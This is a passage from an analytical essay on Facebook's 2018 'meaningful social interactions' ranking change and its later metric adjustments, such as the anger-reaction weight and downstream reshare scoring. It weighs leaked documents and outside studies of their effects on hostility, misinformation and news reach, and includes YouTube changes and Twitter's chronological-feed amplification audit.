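
The change worked by the company's usual measures. Hagey and Horwitz report that in August 2018 tests, MSI slowed the "free fall" in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day, while time on the platform declined. Metz, citing a November 2019 research note, reports that comments and likes between users, revenue, and time spent looking at the News Feed all increased.

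Both accounts could be true, although they seem to conflict. If comments were falling everywhere but more slowly among users with the new ranking, then the new ranking increased comments relative to the old one even though the total fell. Likewise, people may have spent more time on the feed and less on Facebook's other video pages. Neither account includes effect sizes, which makes this explanation hard to check.

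The gains also varied by country and stopped after about a year. Facebook had based the MSI metric on surveys in five countries, and it did not suit every country. In April 2018 Facebook found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September it had chosen 11 countries for a mixture of MSI and more recommended video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer increased the number of sessions.

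None of those tests measured hostility or accuracy. Surveys came closer to testing the purpose Zuckerberg had announced. During the summer of 2018, data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought the quality of their feeds had decreased. These answers are hard to interpret without a holdback for comparison, because people may also have become unhappy with Facebook for other reasons, such as Russian interference in the 2016 election, over which the company had just spent a year defending itself. Facebook seems to have had a holdback. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, 2022) lists a document called "Surveying The 2018 Relevance Ranking Holdout", about an experiment that followed an adjustment to the metric in mid-2018, but does not include the experiment's results.

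The employees who wrote about the harms blamed the points for comments and reshares, not the whole metric. According to one memo, posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy than those from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful. "Misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares", researchers wrote. If the new weights moved reshares up the feed, they could have increased the amount of misinformation in it. But the finding compares reshares with other posts, so it doesn't establish that the feed contained more misinformation than in 2017. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting posts that had traveled beyond the original poster's friends and followers, which started a long argument within Facebook over its predictions of resharing.

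A November 2018 memo, "Does Facebook reward outrage?", examined links to BuzzFeed, an online publisher known for lists and quizzes. Posts with more negative comments got more clicks on the link, and the same pattern held across 13 other popular publishers and domains. The comments may not have caused the clicks, since a provocative article would attract both. Either way, publishers have an incentive to post provocative articles because they get more traffic.

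Employees wrote these documents as posts and notes, often to win an argument with colleagues. A former integrity worker warned in Platformer that outsiders easily misread them for this reason. The documents are good evidence of what Facebook's specialists believed and what complaints they heard, but weaker evidence of how much the feed changed.

### Publishers and political parties adapt

The November memo followed an email from Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, to a senior Facebook official. He cited a BuzzFeed list, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for writing it or arguing with each other about race. At the launch weights, 16,000 significant comments would be worth 480,000 points, or 144,000 if all were between strangers. BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals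 had trouble getting noticed. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

Peretti had a commercial interest in the matter. BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the six months before, according to the data firm Comscore. ABC News lost 12%, the right-wing site Breitbart 46% and Topix, a site for local community forums, 53%. Shaw, whose study of the change is discussed below, cites a 2018 paper by Gruen which found that engagement fell for smaller and non-profit news organizations. These losses were a declared purpose of the change, so they are not evidence that the feed got worse. Facebook reduced the visibility of news again in later years, as *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) documents.

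Some publishers suspected political motives. Mother Jones (2020), a left-leaning magazine that was itself affected, linked the January 2018 changes to Republican pressure and quoted a former News Feed employee who said that managers had ruled out any ranking change that would hurt Breitbart. The 46% drop fits poorly with that account, at least for Breitbart itself. Brad Parscale, digital strategist for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, suspected the opposite bias and told the Journal that "healthy" was a cover word for reducing the spread of conservative videos. He had noticed those videos doing worse as early as mid-2017, before MSI existed.

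Political parties described the clearest change in behavior. Two Facebook researchers reported in April 2019 on what European parties had told the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Parties said engagement with positive posts and posts about policy had fallen dramatically. Some said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They told the researchers they tried not to use such attacks but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

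The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own output, and nobody seems to have counted the posts. The report does not identify the party, and a party that campaigns negatively has good reason to blame Facebook for it. Spain was in a constitutional crisis. Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, found that insults and threats on Spanish pages about political and social issues increased by 43% over the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in fall 2017. That period began before MSI, and the discussion would have been bitter under any ranking.

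Still, the parties' testimony has some weight because it came from several countries with different politics and embarrassed the parties that gave it. It is also evidence that a metric can change the supply of posts.

### Before-and-after studies

Engagement recovered after the change, according to two analyses from outside the company. Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, used monthly data on how Americans viewed, clicked and reacted to links from 1,231 popular news sites. Engagement fell steadily until the end of 2017, then rose until early 2020. Engagement with links to sites outside the news sample followed much the same course, so the cause was probably something about Facebook as a whole. In Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019), the tracking company NewsWhip reported that engagement in the first months of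 2019 was 50% higher than in 2018 and about 10% higher than in 2017.

NewsWhip also found that abortion, religion and guns were prominent among the stories doing well. "Angry" was the most common reaction to political stories, and Fox News drew nearly twice as many angry reactions as any other publisher. Four of the 15 stories on one of NewsWhip's lists were versions of a claim about abortion in New York that the fact-checking site PolitiFact rated false. The most-shared story of the year so far was a 121-word report about a sex offender who might be near Waco, Texas. It got nearly twice as many shares as the runner-up, perhaps because readers elsewhere took "in our area" in the headline to mean their own area. These findings cover only early 2019, and without the same lists for early 2017, it's impossible to tell whether stories that provoke anger had become more common in the feed. Nieman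 Lab also noted that such stories might have become prominent without any help from the ranking.

A study of local parties does have an earlier period and a comparison site. The political scientists Kevin Reuning, Anne Whitesell and Lee Hannah collected engagement with posts by county-level Republican and Democratic parties across the United States. According to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* (2022), the data ran from January 2016 to August 2021 and covered both Facebook and Twitter. For years the two parties' posts had drawn similar engagement. In fall 2018 the Republican posts pulled ahead on Facebook but not on Twitter, even though the Democratic parties posted more often. Kissell (2022), in *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility*, an interview with the researchers, gives the number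 of shares:

| Local parties | January–June 2018 | January–June 2019 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 150,862 | 1,684,586 | 11.2 times |
| Democratic | 222,297 | 800,659 | 3.6 times |

The timing weakens the case that MSI caused the gap. Both columns fall after the January 2018 launch, and the gap opened about eight months after it. Facebook's gradual rollout and its mid-year adjustment of the metric could explain the delay, but the November 2018 midterm elections are an obvious alternative explanation. A general shift in the political mood is less likely, because it should have appeared on Twitter too, unless local Republicans' supporters mainly used Facebook. Reuning said the researchers could not identify the cause without access to the algorithm. Meta, Facebook's parent company, dismissed the link as "implausible" because MSI reduced the amount of public content, including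 posts by parties. That argument is reasonable for the average post, but Mosseri had said in advance that Pages whose posts started conversations would lose less, so some Pages could gain relative to others even as public content shrank overall.

*Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement* (Shaw, 2025) is the most ambitious of these studies. It covers about 811,000 articles from the 35 news outlets with the most engagement on Facebook, from January 2017 to January 2019. Shaw first measured homophily, the tendency of people to be connected to others like themselves. Facebook's data divide American users into five groups, from very liberal to very conservative. For each pair of groups, Shaw estimated how strongly one group's shares in a given month predicted the other group's views the next month. Homophily is high if this link weakens quickly as the groups get further apart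 politically.

It jumped in January 2018 and stayed high. Shaw says it roughly doubled, although the log-scale coefficients imply that it rose to between 2.4 and 3.5 times its earlier level, depending on the formula. We would expect this if Facebook gave more weight to people's close connections, who tend to share their politics.

Shaw then compared outlets by reliability, using a 2017 survey of how Americans rated them. In the year after the change, shares rose by about 23% for outlets below a cutoff at about the level of USA Today and fell by about 20% for those above it. The two groups had followed parallel trends until January 2018, and no such gap appeared in their web traffic or in Google searches for them. This makes it unlikely that the less reliable outlets were becoming more popular everywhere.

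Users also became more partisan in what they shared. Shaw measured how much more likely people were to share news they had seen if it came from their own side, and this rose at the time of the change. The news people saw had become slightly less like-minded, because Facebook was showing fewer posts from publishers they followed, so greater exposure to one-sided news doesn't explain the rise. Shaw argues instead that people share partisan stories more freely when they expect their audience to agree and not criticize them.

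From these changes Shaw calculates that a 1% increase in homophily widens the gap in engagement between unreliable and reliable outlets by 0.41%, increases partisan sharing by 0.46% and makes the average shared headline 0.05% more divisive, as scored by a language model. Because there was only one update, each figure is in effect the change in the outcome around January 2018 divided by the change in homophily around the same date. This makes the strong assumption that homophily caused the whole change in the outcome. But Facebook also gave more weight to comments and reshares and showed fewer of publishers' own posts, and either change could have helped some outlets more than others. For example, an outlet that relied on its Page would lose shares under MSI whatever the politics of its readers' friends.

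Facebook also introduced a "trusted sources" ranking that month, meant to favor outlets that users said they trusted. Shaw finds signs of its effect at the very bottom of the scale, where three outlets rated about as low as Breitbart or Infowars lost engagement. Among the other outlets, this ranking should have helped the reliable ones, so it cannot easily explain why they lost ground. If anything, it would have hidden part of MSI's effect.

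Fraxanet and colleagues studied more outlets, using clicks and experts' ratings of quality, and found a less clear pattern. The share of clicks going to low-quality sites dropped suddenly around March 2018, when one group of such sites almost disappeared from the data. It then rebounded before declining gradually until early 2020. The gap between the news that liberals and conservatives clicked on had been narrowing, but it widened moderately around the time of the change. Some of the disagreement with Shaw may come from the different measures, since people share stories they haven't opened. The disagreement suggests that MSI affected what people shared more than what they read.

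Fraxanet and colleagues also propose a mechanism. People with strong political leanings were more likely than moderates to comment or react angrily each time they saw a news link, but the pattern was weak for shares. A metric that awards 30 points for a comment therefore gives partisans more influence over what other people see, much as the highlight bonus did in D'Ignazi and colleagues' simulations. The data don't record which posts people saw because of the ranking, so the mechanism is plausible but untested. It also fits poorly with 2020, when engagement fell after Facebook reportedly reduced the weight on reshares, yet the partisan gap widened more than it had in 2018. The pandemic and an election may have contributed to that widening.

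Shaw also cites Germano and colleagues, who found that political polarization in Italy rose after the 2018 change. Italy held a general election that March.

### Explaining an angrier feed

Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, responded to the Journal's investigation by saying that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. This is a good argument against blaming MSI for polarization in general, but it does not address the employees' narrower charge that the new weights encouraged people to write hostile posts and helped those posts spread.

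Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, defended the change differently. "Like any optimization, there's going to be some ways that it gets exploited", he said, adding that finding those ways was the job of the company's integrity team. This is close to the optimization explanation of harm, and the history gives that explanation some support. Before 2018, Facebook was worried about passive video. It changed the metric to discourage that, and its researchers were soon worrying about outrage. We would expect this result if any metric goes wrong once publishers and parties learn to exploit it.

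The metric explanation fits the same history at least as well. Facebook's staff traced the trouble to the weights on comments and reshares, and thought that favoring close friends had done some good. Under both explanations, political parties would adapt to whatever the ranking favored. The explanations differ on whether better weights would have given parties something harmless to adapt to. The January 2018 launch doesn't test this, because Facebook launched only one set of weights.

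The before-and-after studies cannot show whether engagement-based ranking made the feed more hostile, because Facebook ranked by engagement both before and after the change and only the metric differed. Facebook did have an unranked feed to compare with at the time. In *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment*, Kantrowitz (2021) reported that the company turned off ranking for 0.05% of users in February 2018 and found that engagement dropped, posts from Groups took up more of the feed and people saw more advertisements. These findings cover use and revenue, so they do not show whether the unranked feed was any less hostile.

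A Facebook employee raised a different objection to ranking in a May 2018 presentation, "Is Ranking Good?", which Cameron and colleagues published. The employee thought ranking probably was good, and called the evidence that people use Facebook less without it "nearly universal". But the employee argued that a good ranking algorithm also hides the posts of friends who bore you, so adding a friend has no drawback, and people add many they hardly know. They then share fewer personal things with this larger audience, and bad content can spread further through it. Ranking would cause this harm whatever weights it used. If the argument is right, ranking may have contributed to the decline in personal posts that MSI was supposed to reverse. Colleagues disagreed in the comments, and the presentation included no test of the argument.

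Other changes in the same months make it even harder to attribute effects to MSI. Facebook had altered its video recommendations in the fall of 2017, and in January 2018 it also announced the trusted-sources ranking and more local news (The Quint, 2018). MSI itself combined new weights for actions, lower weights for interactions between distant connections, and a cut in public content. A holdback could have separated MSI's effects from those of the other changes, provided that Facebook gave the held-back users every other change and measured the tone and accuracy of what they saw. Even then, it would have missed part of the effect, because the Polish party wrote its negative posts for all its followers, and those in the holdback would have received them too.

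## Changing the metric while keeping the ranking system

The January 2018 launch changed too many things at once to test the metric. Facebook later made narrower changes, such as cutting the points for one emoji or dropping one prediction from the sum, and left most of the ranker alone. If the metric causes the harm, changes like these should reduce it even though Facebook still optimizes the feed as hard as before.

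Most of the evidence comes from the documents that Haugen disclosed. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, count more than 1,300 of them. The news site Gizmodo has been publishing them in batches after a committee of outside experts redacts them. The batch on ranking has 37 files, including launch notes for several of the changes below, but Cameron and colleagues left out two parts of a series explaining MSI because they contained sensitive company information. Press accounts of the documents usually give the direction of an effect but seldom its size.

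### The weight on anger

When Facebook made every emoji reaction worth five likes, an employee asked whether this would give the feed "a higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content". Nieman Lab (2021), summarizing the Washington Post's report, adds that the company's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

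Facebook first tried demotion, lowering a post's score after the ranker had calculated it. By 2019 it was demoting posts that drew an unusually high share of angry reactions. A typical demotion halved the score, but a few posts had scores as high as a billion and stayed at the top of the feed even after the cut. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working", one employee wrote. Reweighting avoids this problem because it reduces the points a post gets when the ranker first calculates its score.

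By September 2020 an angry reaction was worth 1.5 likes. Metz quotes an internal post of September 15 announcing that the reaction would be worth nothing from around October 1. Public relations was part of the reason for choosing zero. In July the team had discussed with the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

After the cut to zero, users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change. This is the best single piece of evidence in the leaked documents for the metric explanation, because Facebook reduced harmful content by changing how much an action counted while still ranking by engagement.

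This is not quite a clean test of the anger weight, however, because the September post announced other changes for the same date. A new filter stopped deleted and single-character comments from counting, and the other reactions got new weights, with "haha" and "wow" at 1.5 likes and "love" and "sad" at 2. It is also odd that the last step should have mattered so much. In the earlier example of the wedding photo and the political row, the row loses its lead as soon as the anger weight falls below 3, so the cut from 1.5 to zero would not change the order.

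Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You*, a response to the Post's article, argues that the press exaggerated the role of anger. The Post's headline, "Five points for anger, one for a 'like'", suggests that Facebook gave extra points only to anger, but "love", "haha", "wow" and "sad" also earned five points. Anger was also the least used reaction, and a comment could earn 30 points. Some Facebook employees had defended counting anger reactions because anger can fuel protest against autocratic governments.

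The objection is right about Facebook's intentions, but it has less force against the claim that the weights did harm, because an angry reaction still raised a post's score five times as much as a like. Techdirt also writes that Facebook cut the weight of an angry reaction to that of four likes in 2018, and takes this as a sign that the company noticed the problem quickly. According to Metz, however, all the reactions still had the same weight in December 2019. In both accounts, angry reactions kept raising a post's score until the autumn of 2020.

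### Comments and reshares further down the chain

The weighted sum in the first section counts only what the viewer is likely to do. Facebook's version also had a term called "downstream MSI" for what other people were likely to do later. According to Hagey and Horwitz, a post was more likely to appear in someone's feed if the algorithm predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed down a chain of reshares.

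Suppose the ranker predicts that post C will earn 2 points from the viewer's own actions and 1 point from people further down the chain, and that post D will earn 1 and 4. With the downstream term, D ranks first by 5 points to 3, although this viewer is more likely to interact with C. Without the term, C ranks first by 2 to 1. The term therefore moves posts that viewers are likely to pass on above some that would interest them more.

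In early tests, weakening the term for civic posts (those about politics and social issues) and health posts reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made the change for both categories in the spring of 2020. The choice of categories fits what was said at a workshop of 18 people, most of them from seven large platforms, described in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). Participants said that high engagement often goes with low quality, and that the link is stronger for political and health posts and for posts with high predicted downstream engagement.

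The launch note for the 2020 change is titled "Replacing Downstream Impact for Civic and Health", so Facebook apparently replaced the term with another signal. Some of the improvement may have come from the new signal.

The April 2019 proposal to limit the spread of what Facebook called deep reshares, posts passed along through a chain of reshares, had a similar aim. Social Media Today, a marketing news site, quotes a study of Facebook in which 38% of the views of misinformation in link posts came after at least two reshares, as did 65% of the views of misinformation in photos. For content from Pages, the figure was about 20%. Demoting posts at that depth would therefore reduce views of misinformation by a larger share than views of Page content, without anyone judging whether a post is true. It would also demote harmless posts at the same depth.

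The integrity team wanted to remove the downstream term for every kind of post. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, presented the idea to Zuckerberg and wrote to colleagues in April 2020 that "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". She reported that Zuckerberg was open to testing the change but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

That condition was hard to meet. MSI counts comments and reshares, and the downstream term was meant to increase them, so removing it would almost certainly lower MSI even if users were better off. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between using a quantity as a weight in the ranking formula, a test for whether to launch a change, a team's target for the year and a goal of the whole company. Stepanov's team proposed to change the formula while MSI remained the standard for judging the result. The anger cut avoided this problem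 because Facebook changed MSI itself, so that losing an angry reaction no longer lowered it.

The company did go further in countries where it feared violence. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal post, sets out a one-month test in most of the countries it considered most at risk, excluding the United States. The plan gave 1% of users to each of three changes and 1% to a control group:

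| Change | What it does | Part of the system it alters |
|---|---|---|
| Reshare speed limit | Slows posts that are moving quickly down a chain of reshares | Distribution |
| Reshare depth demotion | Shows fewer posts that are two or more reshares from the original | Distribution |
| Removal of downstream MSI | Drops the predicted downstream points for all posts | The metric |

The employees preferred changes that ignore a post's content because the software that identified civic posts missed many of them in these countries. They wrote that such changes had caught more of the content that could lead to violence in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia than anything else they had. In the test, they planned to measure inflammatory content, misinformation, MSI and the number of sessions. The post announcing this plan contains no results.

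This is the best design in the leaked material for comparing the metric with other causes, because it tests a change of metric alongside two limits on resharing. Facebook's *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a staff memo from the autumn of 2021, argues that misinformation also circulates on WhatsApp, which has no ranking algorithm. If the speed limit on resharing worked and removing the downstream points did not, the cause would be easy resharing, and a platform with a chronological feed could have the same problem. However, the experiment would underestimate the effects of all three changes, because a rumor that 1% of users see less often still spreads through the other 99%.

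### Surveys, quality scores and the passage of time

The changes described so far removed engagement from the metric. A platform can also add measures other than engagement, and Cunningham and colleagues collected evidence on two kinds. The first is a quality score, such as a clickbait rating, which is the same for every viewer of a post. The second is an item-level survey, in which the platform asks a user about a particular post, for example whether it was worth their time.

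Few users see a survey, so the platform trains a model to predict how each user would answer and adds the prediction to the weighted sum. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already did this. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In a later test, it used clicks on the small X that hides a post to predict what people would dislike. The prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%, and users rated posts 3.3% higher for being worth their time and 4.3% higher for leading to useful political discussion.

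Both results favor the metric explanation, although surveys are also proxies. One platform reported that its predictions of survey answers had a correlation of only about 0.2 with users' actual answers, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation. Answers also depend heavily on wording, and people respond differently to "Does this post make you angry?" than to "Do you think this post would make people angry?" They also give nearly everything a 4 or 5 out of 5. Former Facebook employees have said that the company settled on asking whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. A platform that chooses a survey in that way learns little about what users want beyond what it had already decided to demote.

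Another internal Facebook analysis from 2020 gives some support to the optimization explanation. Users rated posts with very high reach, especially the top 1–2%, as good for the world less often than average and as bad for the world more often. We would expect this if engagement is a tolerable proxy for most posts but fails at the extreme, although posts can also reach the top because of their subject or the size of their author's following.

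YouTube has changed its metric in a similar way to Facebook. In 2012 it stopped maximizing clicks alone and began to maximize a combination of clicks and watch time. Later it asked users what they thought of individual videos, trained a neural network to predict their answers, and ranked by those predictions as well. It also lowered the scores of videos that it classified as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". Two of YouTube's changes and one of Facebook's had effects that reversed, or at least looked very different, over time:

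| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube adds watch time to clicks (2012) | Clicks fall | More users keep coming back |
| YouTube demotes "tabloid" videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above that of the holdback after three months |
| Facebook removes many quality scores for a random group | Views of posts up about 0.4% after one month | Lower activity than other users after two years |

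Platforms usually run launch tests for one or two weeks. Results from a test that short would have counted against YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos and in favor of Facebook's removal of quality scores, and both results would have been misleading about what keeps people on the platform. This weakens the case for Zuckerberg's condition, since a short-term loss of MSI might later have become a gain. It also suggests that some of what critics describe as a conflict between profit and users' interests is a conflict between short-term and long-term engagement.

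The long-run evidence, however, consists of only a few examples, some of which come from executives describing their own successes, and a platform has little reason to publicize a quality measure that permanently reduced its number of users. Several platforms at the workshop said that some of their survey-based predictions correlated with long-term use, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this. The YouTube figures show that a platform can change its metric and prosper, but they don't measure harm or whether viewers were better informed or happier.

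### Less politics in the feed, 2021–2024

The largest change of this kind began after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Facebook first reduced political content for a small share of users in the United States, Canada, Brazil and Indonesia and asked them what they thought. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook plans to show users even less political news* (2021) reports that Facebook described the results as positive and extended the test to four more countries that August. Facebook also said it would give less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Nieman Lab pointed out that the company never reveals how it defines "political".

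A Wall Street Journal investigation, which Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out...* quotes at length, found that Facebook had removed predicted comments and shares from the ranking of civic posts entirely, rather than just reducing the emphasis on them. People used Facebook less as a result, and the company accepted the loss. Backstrom had told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

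In late 2021 Zuckerberg and Meta's board went further and ordered staff to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible. This penalized whole subjects, however well users rated the individual posts, whereas earlier changes had redefined what counts as a good post. As a result, views fell more for publishers that Facebook considered high-quality, such as CNN and Fox News, than for outlets that users trusted less. Complaints about misinformation rose, and donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell in the first half of 2022.

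According to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite 'high and inefficient' costs*, engagement with the traditional outlets fell by 40–60% while engagement with less trustworthy ones rose, and Zuckerberg ended the program by the end of June 2022. Techdirt's explanation is that established outlets do most of the reporting on sensitive topics, so a penalty on the topic falls mainly on them. An internal presentation had given a similar warning, that most users wanted at least as much civic content as they were getting but disliked the divisiveness and misinformation within it.

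Facebook then went back to changing the metric, ranking sensitive posts more by what users said they valued. According to the Journal, as quoted by Social Media Today, politics made up less than 3% of views in the feed by early 2023, down from 6% around the 2020 election.

*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* follows the effect on publishers over a longer period. It covers 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organizations from January 2016 to February 2025, and the 7.9 billion reactions to them. For comparison, the researchers collected posts from 21 Pages that have nothing to do with news, such as Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League. They let a statistical procedure find the dates when reactions to news shifted, then looked for changes at Facebook around those dates:

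| Period | Average reactions per news post |
|---|---|
| April 2020 – March 2021 | 2,397 |
| July 2021 – April 2022 | 1,793 |
| April – October 2022 | 1,185 |
| October 2022 – June 2023 | 845 |
| June 2023 – April 2024 | 520 |
| April – December 2024 | 633 |
| From December 2024 | 1,193 |

The fall from the first row to the fifth is 78%. News organizations did not post less over this period, and visits to a subset of their websites stayed fairly stable. Reactions to the non-news Pages rose by 78%. Reactions to news then nearly doubled around January 2025, when Meta announced that it would stop suppressing civic content.

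The comparison with other Pages makes it hard to attribute the drop to a general decline of Facebook. The match in dates is weaker evidence, because the researchers list 399 policy announcements, about one every eight days, so some announcement will fall near any date. The comparison with other Pages may also exaggerate the effect. Space in the feed is limited, so when Facebook removed news, some of the space probably went to Pages like Walmart's, which would make the loss to news look larger. Reactions can also fall faster than views. A ranker that predicts comments and shares shows an article to the readers most likely to respond. If it stops predicting them, it may show the article to just as many people, but they may respond less.

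Low-quality outlets lost the most reactions over the whole period, until outlets of every quality drew about the same number. This seems to contradict the internal finding that trusted publishers suffered more, but the two results use different measures (reactions and views) and different judges of quality, and the internal finding concerns a program that ended in mid-2022. The decline is also measured from the 2020 election, and low-quality outlets do best around presidential elections, so they had more reactions to lose regardless of what Facebook did.

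When the restrictions ended, reactions recovered for low- and medium-quality outlets but not for high-quality ones. The researchers could not tell whether the ranking or the turbulent start of Trump's second term was responsible. Donnelly reports in *Meta's Content Policy Reversal Makes Almost No Difference for News Pubs* that publishers had not seen the extra traffic they hoped for, so more reactions on Facebook did not mean more visits to their sites.

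Similar limits on Instagram affected more than news. Fortune (2024) reports on five accounts with a combined 13.5 million followers, including those of Hillary Clinton and the LGBTQ advocacy group GLAAD. Their average weekly reach per post fell by an estimated 65% over ten weeks. Data from five volunteers without a comparison group cannot establish the size of the effect, but they show that when a platform treats politics as a harm, it can also reduce the reach of voting information and advocacy for minorities.

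### From exposure to well-being and beliefs

Nearly all of these tests measured what people saw. Seeing less misinformation is a benefit in itself, but few tests also measured whether people's beliefs or well-being changed.

The 2018 holdback is an exception. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people, comparing users under MSI ranking with a group it had kept on the old ranking for six months, and found no difference in general well-being. If half the respondents were in each group, a survey of that size would usually detect a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a test from that year in which MSI increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. MSI neither delivered the well-being that Zuckerberg had promised nor made users measurably less happy than the old metric had. The results also suggest that many of the complaints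 about the feed in the summer of 2018 had another cause.

Across platforms, changes in ranking typically move broad outcomes such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. An experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of that size. One platform advised that "a narrow scope works," meaning that it is possible to reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but hard to raise anyone's general well-being. Similarly, when Instagram hid like counts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2% and well-being did not change.

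Opinions of Facebook changed just as little. Throughout the reductions in political content, about 60% of American users said that Facebook had a negative effect on politics.

A small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people, since an average change of 1% may be a 10% change for a tenth of users and no change for the rest. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* describes a relevant experiment, which lasted several months and cut consenting users' exposure to sources that repeatedly publish misinformation by about 70%, far more than any reweighting described here. Exposure was low for most people and concentrated among a few. The cut had no measurable effect on many outcomes that the researchers had specified in advance, even among participants who had previously seen a lot of such content. In a University of Technology Sydney commentary, *Meta-backed research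 finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a misinformation researcher values the experiment because people drawn to fringe content gather in tight clusters that observational studies easily miss. But the experiment could include such people only if they agreed to take part.

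## Twitter audits of which posts the ranking amplifies

Facebook's reweightings replaced one engagement metric with another, so they reveal little about what the feed would have contained without ranking. Twitter could make this comparison because it left a random sample of accounts on the chronological feed when it began ranking its home timeline in 2016. Huszár, Belli and colleagues used this holdback in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) to measure which politicians and news outlets reached more people under the ranking. Researchers outside the company have since collected both feeds from volunteers and automated accounts, and have looked more closely at anger and hostility.

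### The holdback and the amplification measure

Twitter started the holdback in June 2016. It put 1% of all accounts in a group that saw tweets and retweets from followed accounts, newest first, and tracked another 4% that had the same ranked feed as everyone else. It assigned new accounts to the groups at random as people created them. The two groups together had about 9.3 million daily users in the second quarter of 2020.

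Huszár and colleagues took a set of tweets, such as everything a party's politicians posted, and counted the people in each group who saw at least one of them on a given day. Seeing a tweet meant that at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. They then calculated:

amplification = ((R + 1) / (4C + 4) − 1) × 100%

R is the number of people in the ranked group who saw at least one of the tweets that day, and C is the number in the chronological group. The 4 corrects for the ranked group being four times as large, and the added constants prevent division by zero. Suppose 1,000 people in the chronological group and 6,000 in the ranked group saw a tweet by some party. Equal reach would be 4,000 people in the ranked group, so the amplification is 6,001/4,004 − 1, or about 50%.

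The measure counts the people who see at least one tweet, not the number of views, so an account can easily score above zero. According to internal Twitter tests that Milli and colleagues cite, people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. That feed also includes some tweets from accounts they do not follow, such as tweets that a friend liked. The extra time and the added tweets both raise the chance that a person sees at least one tweet from almost any account. An amplification of 50% therefore does not prove that the ranking favors politics over other topics, and the difference between two parties is more informative than the figure for either.

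The experiment probably understates such differences because people on the chronological feed still saw what friends with ranked feeds retweeted. Users in the ranked group could also switch temporarily to "latest Tweets first", and the researchers still counted them as ranked.

### Politicians and news sources

The political results cover 3,634 accounts of national legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany, from April to mid-August 2020. The ranking amplified every major party, some by more than 200%. In every country except Germany, where the difference was not significant, it amplified the main party of the mainstream right significantly more than its counterpart on the left. The gap was widest in Canada (Conservatives 167%, Liberals 43%) and the United Kingdom (Conservatives 176%, Labour 112%).

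Where far-left or far-right parties had substantial representation, such as Vox in Spain and the AfD in Germany, the ranking usually amplified them less than moderate parties in the same country. Whether a party was in government made no consistent difference.

When Huszár and colleagues calculated amplification for each politician separately, the tilt disappeared. Some individuals gained as much as 400% and others lost reach, but party membership had no significant association with the result. This is possible because audiences overlap. Imagine two parties with two politicians each, and suppose that nobody on the chronological feed sees both politicians from the same party:

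| People reached per 1,000 users | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four politicians | 100 | 200 | 100% |
| Party A, if ranking shows both its politicians to the same people | 200 | 200 | 0% |
| Party B, if ranking shows its politicians to different people | 200 | 400 | 100% |

In this example, ranking doubles every politician's reach, but only party B reaches more people as a party. The group figure also depends most on the politicians with the largest audiences, while the individual comparison weights all politicians equally. The finding that right-wing parties as a whole reached more additional people therefore does not show that the ranking favored a typical conservative politician over a typical left-wing one.

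The differences between American news sources were much smaller. The researchers identified about 100 million tweets that linked to articles from outlets rated for political bias by the company AllSides. Partisan outlets gained more than centrist ones, and outlets on the right gained slightly more than those on the left, which gained 12%. With ratings from another company, Ad Fontes, outlets on the left again gained relatively little (10.5%), but the other categories hardly differed, except that neutral outlets gained less. The two companies disagree mostly about outlets on the left, so some of the apparent tilt depends on who does the rating. Gains also varied within categories. Fox News, for example, gained more than similar outlets, and Breitbart gained less.

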